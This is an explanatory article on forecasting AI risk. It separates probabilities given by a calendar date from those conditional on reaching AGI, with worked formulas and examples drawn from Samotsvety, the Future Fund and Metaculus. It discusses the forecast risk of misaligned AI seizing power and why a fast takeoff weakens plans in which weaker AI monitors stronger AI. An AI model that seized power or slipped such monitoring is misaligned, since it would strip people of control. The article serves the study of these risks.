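# Forecasting AI risk by a calendar date or given a milestone

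## Three questions that can be asked about one risk

A forecast of AI risk is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause some serious harm, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some forecasters give the chance of the harm by a calendar date. Others give the chance of the harm once AI reaches a milestone, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Still others combine the two and give the chance of the harm if AGI arrives by a certain year. One person can give a different number for each without contradiction, because AGI may come late or never, and harm may not follow it at once.

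### The Samotsvety forecasts of 2022

In September 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety published several kinds of AI risk forecast together. The group had begun as a team on the forecasting platform INFER and recruited mostly people with strong records on public forecasting sites. Eli Lifland, one of its founders, collected answers from eleven members and reported them in *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*. For each question, he dropped the highest and lowest forecasts, converted each remaining probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), took the geometric mean of the odds, and converted the result back to a probability.

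| Question | Group forecast | Range | Futures with an earlier catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 3–91.5% | Left out |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 45–99.5% | Left out |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 4–98% | Kept in |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 10–70% | Kept in |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 45–80% | Kept in |

A misaligned takeover is a seizure of power by AI systems whose goals differ from those their makers intended. Existential catastrophe is broader and covers extinction and any other drastic and lasting loss of humanity's prospects. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The group used the FTX Foundation's definition of AGI, which is AI that transforms the world as profoundly as cheap, complete substitutes for human labour would. The foundation, a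 charity, had requested three of the five forecasts.

### Dated, milestone-conditional and doubly conditioned

A conditional probability is the chance that one thing is true, assuming that another is. The calculation includes only the futures in which the assumption holds. If AGI arrives in 80 of 100 equally likely futures, and catastrophe follows in 20 of those 80, the probability of catastrophe given AGI is 20 out of 80, or 25%. The overall probability of catastrophe from AGI is 20 out of 100, or 20%.

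A **dated probability** is the probability that the harm happens by a stated calendar date. Samotsvety's 25% for takeover by 2100 is an example, although members set aside futures in which some other catastrophe came before the relevant kind of AI. Without that exclusion, their probability would be somewhat lower. The other 75% includes futures in which powerful AI arrives and no takeover follows, as well as futures in which such AI has not arrived by 2100.

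A **milestone-conditional probability** is the probability of the harm given that the milestone is reached, whenever that happens. Samotsvety published no number of exactly this kind. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, comes close because it ties the outcome to the arrival of AGI and leaves the arrival date open. Metaculus also ran a dated question on whether AI would cut the human population below 5,000 before 2100. At one point both forecasts were 2%, though the first covers five years after an unknown date and the second covers most of a century. The five-year forecast has since fallen to 1%.

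A **doubly conditioned probability** is the probability of the harm given that the milestone is reached in or by a stated year. Samotsvety's 38% is an example. It assumes that AGI arrives by 2070 but sets no deadline for the catastrophe. If AGI came in 2065 and a takeover in 2110, the takeover would count towards the 38% but not the 25%.

Let M be the date of the milestone and H the date of the harm, each infinite if the event never happens. The dated probability is P(H ≤ 2100), the milestone-conditional probability is P(H < ∞ | M < ∞), and the doubly conditioned probability is P(H < ∞ | M ≤ 2070), where the bar means "given that". The 73% for AGI by 2100 is P(M ≤ 2100), which does not involve H.

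The double condition in Samotsvety's question also appeared in a prize competition that the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced in the same month. The fund stated its views and offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would change them. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the announcement, gave a 15% probability of extinction or a drastic loss of potential through loss of control of AGI, conditional on AGI by 2070. Samotsvety's 38% has the same condition but covers every way that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, not only loss of control. FTX went bankrupt within months and the prizes lapsed. In 2023 another grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, ran a smaller contest with nearly the same question but newly defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

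### Arrival, lag and hazard

To convert the probability of a harm given a milestone into its probability by a calendar date, a forecaster has to know when the milestone is likely to be reached and how long the harm would take to follow.

The **arrival distribution** is a forecaster's set of probabilities for when the milestone is reached, including the chance that it never is. Samotsvety gave two points on its distribution, 32% by 2042 and 73% by 2100, which leaves 27% for later or never. Beckstead described the whole curve as roughly a trapezoid from 2022 to 2100, about twice as high at the start as at the end, with a long tail beyond 2100 for stagnation and unforeseen difficulty. This fits his other answers, 20% by the start of 2043 and 60% by the start of 2100. A straight line falling from 1.03% a year in 2022 to 0.52% a year in 2100 gives a total of 60%, with very nearly 20% before 2043.

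The **lag** is the time between the milestone and the harm, if the harm follows. If AGI arrived in 2035 and a takeover followed in 2038, the lag would be three years. Forecasters on Metaculus have estimated a related delay, from a weak form of AGI to the first superintelligent AI. Their median in 2026 is 28 months, and the middle half of their distribution runs from about eight months to almost ten years. If only a superintelligent AI could carry out a takeover, the lag measured from weak AGI would include all of that delay.

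A **hazard** is the probability per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the takeover hazard is 2% a year, every year that begins without a takeover carries a 2% chance of one. Hazard is easy to confuse with the height of the arrival curve, but in Beckstead's trapezoid the hazard rises while the curve falls. Seen from 2022, the chance that AGI arrives in a particular year drops from 1.03% at the start to 0.52% in 2100. But by 2100 AGI is still missing in only 40% of futures, so the hazard in those futures is 0.52/0.40, or about 1.3% a year, which is higher than the initial 1.03%.

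### A misreading and its correction

Future Matters, a newsletter about humanity's long-term future, reported Samotsvety's 38% and 25% in a single sentence, and at first added that takeover was roughly two thirds of overall AI risk, which is 25 divided by 38. That ratio does not give takeover's share of the risk, because the 38% applies only to futures with AGI by 2070, while the 25% also has to cover futures in which no such AI ever arrives.

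Lifland wrote in to point this out and offered a better calculation. He first made the takeover figure conditional on transformative AI. If transformative AI arrives by 2100 in 81 futures out of 100, and all 25 takeovers fall among those 81, then the chance of takeover given transformative AI is 25/81, or 31%. He then divided this by the 38%, which was already conditional, to get about 82%. The newsletter's editors accepted the correction and changed the text to "roughly four fifths". They kept the 38% and the 25% next to each other, still without the qualification about earlier catastrophes.

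Lifland's figure is closer to what the group believed, but the 31% and the 38% still differ in their dates as well as in the harm they measure. The 31% applies to futures with transformative AI by 2100 and includes only takeovers up to 2100, so if the technology arrives in 2095, only a takeover in the next five years is included. The 38% applies to futures with AGI by 2070 and includes a catastrophe at any later time.

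The 31% also uses a different milestone from the 38%, transformative AI rather than the FTX Foundation's AGI. The rider on the takeover question used a third category, "APS-AI", meaning advanced, planning and strategically aware systems. The term comes from a report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. An APS-AI system might seize power before AI had transformed anything else, in which case some of the 25 takeovers would fall outside the 81 futures and 25/81 would be too high.

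Another mismatch is that members left out earlier catastrophes when they answered the two questions behind the 31%, but included them for the 38%. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 already rules out any disaster that would have prevented it. It doesn't rule out a nuclear war after which AI development continued, and such a war might well change how dangerous the later arrival of AGI was.

Averaging adds a smaller error, because dividing one group average by another does not give the average of the members' own ratios. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% for takeover and 50% for transformative AI, and another gives 40% and 90%. Their conditional probabilities are 20% and 44%, which Samotsvety's method would combine into 31%. Combining the original answers first and then dividing gives 29%.

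The result also depends on whose answers are used. Lifland reported separate figures for five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with AI risk, before they joined. They gave 14% for takeover, 86% for transformative AI and 23% for existential catastrophe given AGI by 2070. The same two divisions then give 71% instead of 82%. The group seems to have thought of AI catastrophe mostly as takeover, and Lifland wrote that he did. Calculating a precise share would have required also asking members for the probability of takeover under the same condition as the 38%.

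Another reader wondered why Samotsvety's 25% was about ten times the 2 to 2.5% on Metaculus. The replies were mostly about the skill and effort of the two groups. Lifland guessed that fewer than a fifth of the people forecasting AI on Metaculus had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. That may explain part of the gap. But it is hard to judge the forecasters without first checking that both forecasts were about the same harm, since an AI takeover could leave most people alive.

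### Where AGI timelines stand in 2026

If everyone expected AGI in the same year, converting between these probabilities would be a minor chore. In 2026 forecasters are decades apart.

The shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a research group where Lifland now works. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly that an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The main new evidence was an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate.

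Forecasters on Metaculus expect the first general AI system a few years later. Their median date is November 2030, and the middle half of their distribution runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, reports much later dates. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. Because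 the experts' 2050 date is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves their even-odds date to the later 2050s.

Definitions account for part of this spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But the review also found that some people with similar training reached very different conclusions from the same data. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a different group of respondents, many of them junior AI professionals. Half of the group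 expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, and the 2023 survey had used the same term for the milestone with a median of 2047.

One forecaster's range of arrival dates can be just as wide. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives August forecasts for an "automated coder", meaning AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Lifland put a 10% chance on June 2027 or earlier, with a median of January 2030 and a 90% point of October 2070. Kokotajlo's 90% point was April 2030. These forecasts also change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 by April. By August it was November 2027.

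Recent results favour the forecasters who expected faster progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to doubt the later dates, though 18 months is too short a period to settle a forecast for 2050.

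Suppose a typical Metaculus forecaster and a typical expert on the institute's panel both believe that AGI, once it arrives, carries a 30% risk of immediate catastrophe. If we ignore their different definitions of AGI, the forecaster gives it at least a 75% chance of arriving by 2039, and the expert gives it about 20%. Their probabilities of catastrophe by 2039 are then at least 22% and about 6%. Someone who saw only those two figures would think the two disagreed about how dangerous AGI is.

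## How a timeline and a later risk combine into a probability by a date

If any catastrophe from AGI would happen as soon as AGI arrives, the chance of catastrophe by 2039 is the chance of AGI by 2039 multiplied by the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. If the catastrophe could come later, the arrival year also matters, because AGI in 2028 would leave eleven years for it to happen before the deadline, while AGI in 2038 would leave one. The forecaster therefore has to multiply the chance that AGI arrives in each year by the chance that it causes a catastrophe between then and 2039, and add up the results.

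### The formula

Take all the futures in which the harm happens by some date T, and sort them by the year in which the milestone arrived. No future falls into two groups, so the probabilities of the groups add up to the dated probability. Each group's probability is the chance that the milestone arrives in that year, times the chance that the harm then follows before the deadline. One group is left over, made up of futures in which the harm came without the milestone. With M and H again for the dates of the milestone and the harm, and L for the lag, this gives

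P(H ≤ T) = Σ P(M = t) × P(L ≤ T − t | M = t) + P(H ≤ T and H < M),

where the sum (Σ) runs over every year t up to T.

P(M = t) is the probability, taken from the arrival distribution, that the milestone arrives in year t. It already accounts for the chance that a war or a ban stops AI development first, because the milestone does not arrive in year t in those futures.

P(L ≤ T − t | M = t) is the chance that the harm follows within the time left. It equals the eventual risk (the chance that the harm ever follows) multiplied by the share of that risk that falls before the deadline. If the eventual risk is 20% and half of it falls within the first seven years, a milestone reached seven years before the deadline carries a 10% risk of harm by the deadline. The eventual risk can depend on the arrival year in this formula, but the example below holds it fixed.

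The last term covers harm that doesn't require the milestone. For example, an AI well short of AGI might help someone start a deadly pandemic. A dated probability has to include such cases, but a milestone-conditional probability leaves them out unless the milestone arrives afterwards.

The size of this term depends partly on definitions. Beckstead's announcement for the Future Fund defines AGI to include any AI that causes extinction or drastically limits humanity's future. A loss of control that ends in extinction therefore cannot come before AGI, so the last term is zero for the fund's question.

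### A worked example

Suppose the milestone has a constant hazard and a median arrival time of ten years. Once it arrives, there is a 20% chance that harm eventually follows. In the futures where harm does follow, the lag between the milestone and the harm is exponential with a mean of ten years, so the chance of harm is the same in every year until it happens. For now, this example excludes harm that could occur without the milestone.

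If the hazard of reaching the milestone is constant, it can be calculated from the median arrival time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of AI regulation, gives the general rule that hazards add up over time and a cumulative hazard of x produces a probability of 1 − e^(−x). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. A 50% probability requires a cumulative hazard of ln 2, or about 0.693, so a ten-year median implies a hazard of 0.0693 a year. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the start of a given year, the chance that it arrives during that year is about 6.7%.

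The table shows this sum for the probability of harm within 25 years, using five-year blocks. The third column averages over the arrival times within each block.

| Milestone arrives in years | Chance of arrival then | Chance of harm by year 25, given arrival then | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 29.3% | 17.9% | 5.24% |
| 5–10 | 20.7% | 16.5% | 3.43% |
| 10–15 | 14.6% | 14.3% | 2.09% |
| 15–20 | 10.4% | 10.6% | 1.10% |
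| 20–25 | 7.3% | 4.5% | 0.33% |
| **Total** | **82.3%** | | **12.19%** |

Early arrivals account for most of the probability because they are more likely than late ones under a constant hazard and they leave more time before the deadline. Arrivals in the last five years before the deadline make up 7.3% of futures but add only a third of a percentage point to the total probability.

Multiplying the 82.3% chance of arrival by the 20% risk gives 16.5%, which is 4.3 points above 12.2% because it includes futures in which the milestone arrives within 25 years but the harm comes after the 25 years are over. The remaining 3.5 points of the 20% risk come from futures in which the milestone takes more than 25 years to arrive.

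Replacing the blocks with an integral gives an exact expression for any date. With a for the hazard of the milestone (0.0693), b for the rate of the lag (one over its mean, or 0.1) and r for the eventual risk (0.2), the dated probability is

r × [1 − (b·e^(−aT) − a·e^(−bT)) / (b − a)],

provided that a and b differ. The next table applies it to three dates, and then again with a median of 20 years.

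| Harm within | Median arrival 10 years | Median arrival 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| 25 years | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| 75 years | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| Ever | 20% | 20% |

Doubling the median timeline lowers the 25-year probability by a third and the 75-year probability by a tenth. The risk given the milestone is 20% in both columns, so someone who moves from the left column to the right has changed only their view of how fast AI will progress.

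The bottom row equals the conditional risk only because a constant hazard makes the milestone certain to arrive eventually. If there were a 10% chance that it never arrives, and the timing were otherwise the same, every figure in the table would fall by a tenth and the bottom row would be 18%.

Harm that can occur without the milestone would raise the figures. If its hazard is 0.1% a year until the milestone arrives, the 25-year probability rises from 12.2% to 13.3%. This small annual hazard adds up because in many futures the milestone takes a long time to arrive.

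### How much the lag matters

A mean lag of ten years is an assumption made for the arithmetic, and some modellers think the harm would follow far sooner. Gan considers the period from the automated coder to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project gives 18 months for this period at full speed, and a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control during it, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39. The 75% is a judgement made for a worked example.

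If the lag in the 20% example were exactly 18 months, the 25-year probability would rise from 12.2% to 16.1%, and the 10-year probability would more than double, from 4.0% to 8.9%. The 75-year probability would barely change. So two people who agree on the arrival date and the eventual risk can still give very different probabilities for the next decade if one expects a sudden catastrophe and the other a slow one.

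The timing can be even more uneven within a fast takeoff. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how growing computing power affects agreements to restrain AI, also gives a 75% chance of catastrophe during an unrestrained takeoff. It puts three quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last three months. By the rule above, the probability of catastrophe is 29% when those three months begin. A deadline at that point would exclude more than half of the catastrophes.

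This matters to someone forecasting for a particular quarter after the milestone has arrived, but it has little effect on a forecast made years ahead, because the arrival date is then uncertain by much more than three months.

### What news does to the 25-year figure

Suppose five years pass and the milestone has not arrived. The original deadline is now 20 years away instead of 25, and the probability of harm by that date has dropped from 12.2% to 9.8%. The risk given the milestone is still 20%, since nobody has made AI safer. The probability by the deadline fell because the milestone did not arrive early, and early arrivals contributed most to the total.

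The drop appears only because the deadline is fixed. If the forecaster had asked about "the next 25 years" both times, the answer would have been 12.2% both times, because under a constant hazard the milestone's chance of arriving within 25 years stays the same until it arrives. Forecasts for a fixed date will therefore tend to fall while the milestone fails to appear, but forecasts for a rolling window need not.

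If the milestone instead arrives today, the only remaining delay is the lag between the milestone and the harm. When harm does follow, it comes within 25 years in 92% of cases, so the probability by that date rises from 12.2% to 18.4%. The risk of an AI catastrophe by mid-century has then risen by half, but the 20% risk given the milestone is again unchanged, so the increase doesn't mean that anyone has discovered a new danger in the technology.

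Today's 12.2% already accounts for these possible changes. The milestone has a 29.3% chance of arriving during the first five years, in which case the risk by year 25 averages 17.9%. If it doesn't arrive in that time, which has a 70.7% chance, the risk by year 25 is 9.8%. The weighted average is 12.2%. A forecaster who expects to raise the figure when the milestone arrives must also expect to lower it gradually for as long as it doesn't.

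Safe years *after* the milestone do bear on the conditional risk. If the milestone arrives and ten years pass without harm, that rules out 63% of the probability originally given to harm, and the chance that harm still lies ahead falls from 20% to 8.4%.

A constant hazard also fails to reflect that a long wait is a reason to think the milestone is harder. Tom Davidson built a forecasting method on this idea in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, published in 2021 by Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy). Davidson starts with probability distributions for how much input it takes to develop AGI, then shifts weight between them based on the failure to develop it so far.

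Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains the simplest version, in which every calendar year since 1956 is one trial. By 2021, 65 trials had failed, and each failure lowers the estimated chance of AGI in the next year. Davidson also tried other definitions of a trial, such as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. If that amount doubles every six months, a year contains about 139 trials. Under this definition, the evidence from a year without AGI depends on how much computing power grew that year.

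In a variant of the example, the forecaster gives even chances to a median arrival time of 5 years and one of 20 years. The risk within 25 years starts at 11.9%, close to the original figure. After five years without the milestone, the probability of the shorter timeline falls from 50% to 37%, because a wait of that length is more likely if the milestone is hard to reach. The risk by the original date is then 8.9%, a fall of a quarter, compared with a fall of a fifth under the constant hazard.

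In practice, the evidence has mostly moved forecast dates closer. Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, far below what the Metaculus forecasts now imply, and Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved closer during 2026 even though none had appeared. Fast progress towards a milestone can easily outweigh the fact that it hasn't arrived. In the original example, news that cut the median from ten years to five would raise the 25-year probability from 12.2% to 15.7%, with the eventual risk still at 20%.

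### Working backwards from a dated figure

A forecaster can also work backward from a dated probability to the risk given the milestone. To account for the lag, the forecaster divides by the chance that the milestone arrives early enough for any harm it causes to have occurred by that date. In the example, that chance is 60.9% for year 25, and dividing 12.2% by 60.9% gives the original 20%.

Dividing by the 82.3% chance of arrival gives 14.8%, the probability of harm by year 25 given that the milestone arrives by year 25. Like the 31% that Lifland obtained from Samotsvety's forecasts, this figure leaves out harm after the deadline.

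Writers sometimes skip the division. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI this century as the probability that superintelligent AI, if created, would cause one. It does so on the explicit assumption that superintelligence is very likely to arrive this century.

With that assumption, the shortcut introduces little error. One survey listed in the paper gave a 75% chance of superintelligence by 2070, and 10% divided by 75% is only 13%. For a reader who gave superintelligence at most a 50% chance of arriving this century, the same 10% would imply a conditional risk of at least 20%. The conditional risk would be higher still if the lag after arrival were long enough for some catastrophes to happen after the period ended. The period's end date was also slightly wrong, because Ord's estimate ran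 to 2120.

### Converting the Future Fund's 15%

The Future Fund's 2022 prize competition produced a well-documented attempt to convert in the other direction. Beckstead put a 15% probability on a catastrophe through loss of control, "conditional on AGI being developed by 2070". As with Samotsvety's 38%, the year is a deadline for AGI, not for the catastrophe.

Rose Hadshar wrote up the AI forecasts from a 2022 tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute. To compare them with other published estimates, Hadshar needed to convert the Future Fund's 15% risk given AGI by 2070 into an unconditional probability. The fund had not published a probability of AGI by 2070, but a straight line between its 20% for 2043 and its 60% for 2100 gives 39% for 2070. Multiplying 39% by 15% gives 5.8%, which appears in the resulting table as "Future Fund, 2070, 5.8%". Nearby entries give 5% by 2070 from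 Carlsmith and 1.9% by 2100 from Metaculus. The year in those two estimates is a deadline for the harm, whereas 2070 in the Future Fund entry is a deadline only for AGI.

The choice of interpolation barely changes the result. Beckstead's trapezoid, which puts more probability on the early decades, implies about 41% by 2070 instead of 39%. The product is then 6.2%, still roughly 6%.

The product is the probability that AGI arrives by 2070 *and* a catastrophe follows at some time, or P(M ≤ 2070 and H < ∞). This overestimates the risk of catastrophe by 2070 because it includes catastrophes that happen after 2070 from AGI developed by then. The two probabilities would be equal only if the harm always followed immediately.

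The product is also not the risk of catastrophe by 2100. It is too low because it leaves out catastrophes before 2100 from AGI developed between 2070 and 2100, and too high because it includes catastrophes after 2100 from AGI developed before 2070. Without knowing the lag between AGI and catastrophe, we cannot tell whether the product is too high or too low overall.

The table below uses Beckstead's curve with exponential lags of different lengths to show how large these errors might be. It assumes that AGI arriving after 2070 would carry the same 15% risk, although the fund gave no figure for that case.

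| Mean lag | Catastrophe by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2100 | AGI by 2070 and catastrophe ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| 10 years | 5.1% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| 50 years | 2.3% | 4.8% | 6.2% |

With a lag of ten years or less, the product is a fair approximation to the risk by 2070 and understates the risk by 2100 by about a quarter to a third. With a mean lag of 50 years, it overstates both risks, and overstates the risk by 2070 by a factor of nearly three. Few people who worry about loss of control expect a lag that long, so the 5.8% was probably close to what Beckstead would have said about 2070. This is a guess about Beckstead's view of the lag, because the announcement included no question about the lag and did not state that view.

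Hadshar also listed a second figure, 1.4% by 2070, based on the lower thresholds at which the fund would have paid its main prizes. These were 10% for AGI by 2043, 30% for AGI by 2100, and 7% for the conditional risk. Interpolating between the two AGI thresholds gives 19.5% by 2070, and 7% of that is 1.4%. This figure has the same ambiguity about dates. Hadshar put both figures in a row for human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, but the fund's question also covered futures in which people survive with drastically reduced prospects.

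An entrant could have won a prize on the 2043 question by persuading the fund that AGI was much closer, without changing its 15% estimate. Separating the timeline from the danger helps locate a disagreement. But to calculate the risk by a given date, the fund would also have needed to ask how soon after AGI the catastrophe would come. Open Philanthropy's 2023 replacement contest did not ask this either. It asked for the probability of AGI only by 2043, so its two answers would not have been enough to calculate even the 5.8%.

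## Why the risk given a milestone depends on when it arrives

The worked example in the previous section kept the risk given the milestone at 20%, whatever year the milestone arrived. Few forecasters believe the risk is that constant. AGI built in 2060 would probably use different technology from AGI built in 2028 and belong to a different organisation, and it would have decades more safety research behind it. A single figure for the risk "given AGI" is therefore an average over all the years in which AGI might arrive, weighted by how likely each year is.

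Let r(t) be the eventual risk if the milestone arrives in year t. The risk given that the milestone arrives by year T is then

P(H < ∞ | M ≤ T) = Σ P(M = t) × r(t) / P(M ≤ T),

where the sum runs over every year up to T. Adding "by 2040" to a question drops all the futures in which AGI arrives after 2040 and averages over the rest. If r(t) is the same in every year, the deadline makes no difference. If early AGI is more dangerous than late AGI, an earlier deadline gives a higher risk.

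### Lifland's breakdown of 2022

In September 2022, the same month as the Samotsvety forecasts, Lifland started *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022) to ask how people's estimates of AI risk varied with the date of AGI. He knew of no survey that had asked this, and he posted the first answer. He put the overall chance of existential catastrophe from AI at about 50%. He then divided the future into five periods and estimated, for each one, the probability that AGI would arrive then and the risk of catastrophe if it did. The last column below follows from his figures.

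| AGI arrives | Probability | Risk if it arrives then | Product | Risk given arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% | 65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80% | 60.6% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40% | 56.4% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50% | 53.8% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10% | 50.45% |

The products add up to 50.45%, close to the 50% he started from. But his risk was about 56% given AGI by 2040 and about 54% given AGI by 2060.

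Samotsvety and the Future Fund both used 2070 as the deadline for AGI. Lifland did not split the period after 2060, so his estimate of the risk given AGI by 2070 could be between 50.45% and 53.8%. If the other members of Samotsvety also thought that later AGI would be safer, their 38% estimate given AGI by 2070 was somewhat higher than their estimate would have been without a deadline.

Lifland's five probabilities add up to 100%, so they assign no probability to AGI never arriving. If 10 of the 38 percentage points in the last row were assigned to that outcome, the overall risk would drop to about 46%, because futures without AGI contain no catastrophe from it. The risk given AGI would rise slightly, to 51%, because late and relatively safe arrivals would make up a smaller share of all arrivals.

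The first of the five periods has now passed without AGI. Removing it only changes the average risk from 50.45% to 50.3%. The general move towards shorter timelines has a larger effect. The 2026 Metaculus forecasts for general AI imply probabilities of very roughly 42, 38, 12 and 8% for the remaining four periods. With those weights and Lifland's 2022 risks, the average is about 56%. So a forecaster can raise their estimate of the risk given AGI by more than five points without changing their mind about how dangerous AGI would be in any particular year.

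### Why early AGI might be more dangerous

The simplest reason is that an earlier milestone leaves people less time to prepare. Lifland expected hard technical work to prevent a catastrophe in 20 of every 100 futures without much help from governments, and he thought longer timelines would help in those futures by giving the field of AI safety time to grow. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese guessed that superintelligent AI created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Lifland's figures fall more slowly, by about two thirds of a point a year from the late 2020s to the mid-2030s and a third of a point a year after that.

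Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The later dates would allow eight or eighteen more years of progress in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, perhaps with help from AI at today's level. Governments and philanthropists would also have more time to notice the danger and spend money on reducing it.

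More years before AGI do not necessarily mean more useful alignment research. McAleese listed diminishing returns as one reason progress on alignment might slow, and pointed out that research becomes more relevant as AGI gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system. Lifland worried that under some assumptions a longer timeline could leave less time with strong AI systems to study. If most of the useful work happens in the last two years before AGI, it matters less whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

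The best reply to the argument from preparation is that today's methods might be unusually safe. Taylor and MacAskill consider this the most convincing point against their own view. Developers begin by training current models on human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of human values. A system that had learned only by winning strategy games would not start with that understanding. If AGI comes soon, it will probably come from current methods, whereas AGI in 2045 might come from something harder to align. Taylor and MacAskill still thought it quite likely that the risk of AI takeover is lower on longer timelines.

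They also expect early AGI to bring a faster takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating research to superintelligence. AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs and more chip factories. Software is the fastest of these to improve and probably the first that AI will automate, so an early takeoff would come mostly from better software. Also, if each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, AGI will arrive later and progress after it will be slower. A fast takeoff is dangerous partly because many safety plans use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones, and these plans work less well if the capability gap between the two grows quickly.

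Forecasters dispute the link between early arrival and fast takeoff. The link appears in the simulations behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), but Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, was not sure the link was right. He suspected that a late takeoff might be extremely fast because so much computing power would be available by then. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a slow takeoff makes timelines shorter, because AI systems that fall short of AGI would already be speeding up research. On that view, early AGI would suggest that progress had been gradual.

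### Why late AGI might be more dangerous

Kokotajlo worries about a hardware overhang, a large stock of computing power that AI developers could suddenly put to use. If someone discovered the key idea behind AGI in 2050, they could immediately run it on far more hardware than exists today. McAleese added that cheap hardware would let more organisations build superintelligent AI, including some that could not afford a safety team. Small projects are also harder for inspectors to find.

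This argument assumes that there is less spare computing power now than there will be later, which isn't obvious. Companies can still increase their spending on chips, so AGI that arrived very soon would also have room to expand quickly. A late arrival also need not leave hardware idle. If developers use new chips as fast as factories make them, capabilities will rise along with the hardware instead of jumping suddenly. A large amount of spare computing power is more likely after a long ban on training, or after a breakthrough that makes much better use of existing chips.

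Coordination may also get harder over time. In 2023 only a few companies, all Western, could build the most advanced AI, and most of their leaders acknowledged that it might be very dangerous. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that year that short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination, because they seemed to make coordination easier and leave less of an overhang. Taylor and MacAskill expect the United States to be ahead if AI research is automated in 2027, but think China is about as likely as the United States to be ahead by 2045. McAleese feared that war or worsening relations between great powers could break down cooperation and speed up a technological race.

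Lifland expected that in another 20 of every 100 futures, governments or companies would help avert a catastrophe by slowing AI down. He was unsure whether longer timelines made such a slowdown more or less likely. With more time, the companies leading the race might care less about alignment, but there would probably also be more warning shots, meaning accidents that alarm people without destroying them. Overall, he thought extra time would help slightly.

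How the risk changes over time also depends on which harm the forecaster considers. Taylor and MacAskill estimated the chance of AI takeover and also the chance that, assuming AI did not take over, fewer than twenty people would come to control nearly all the world's resources within about a century.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 24% | 19.9% |
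| 2035 | 20% | 13.5% |
| 2045 | 25% | 19.9% |

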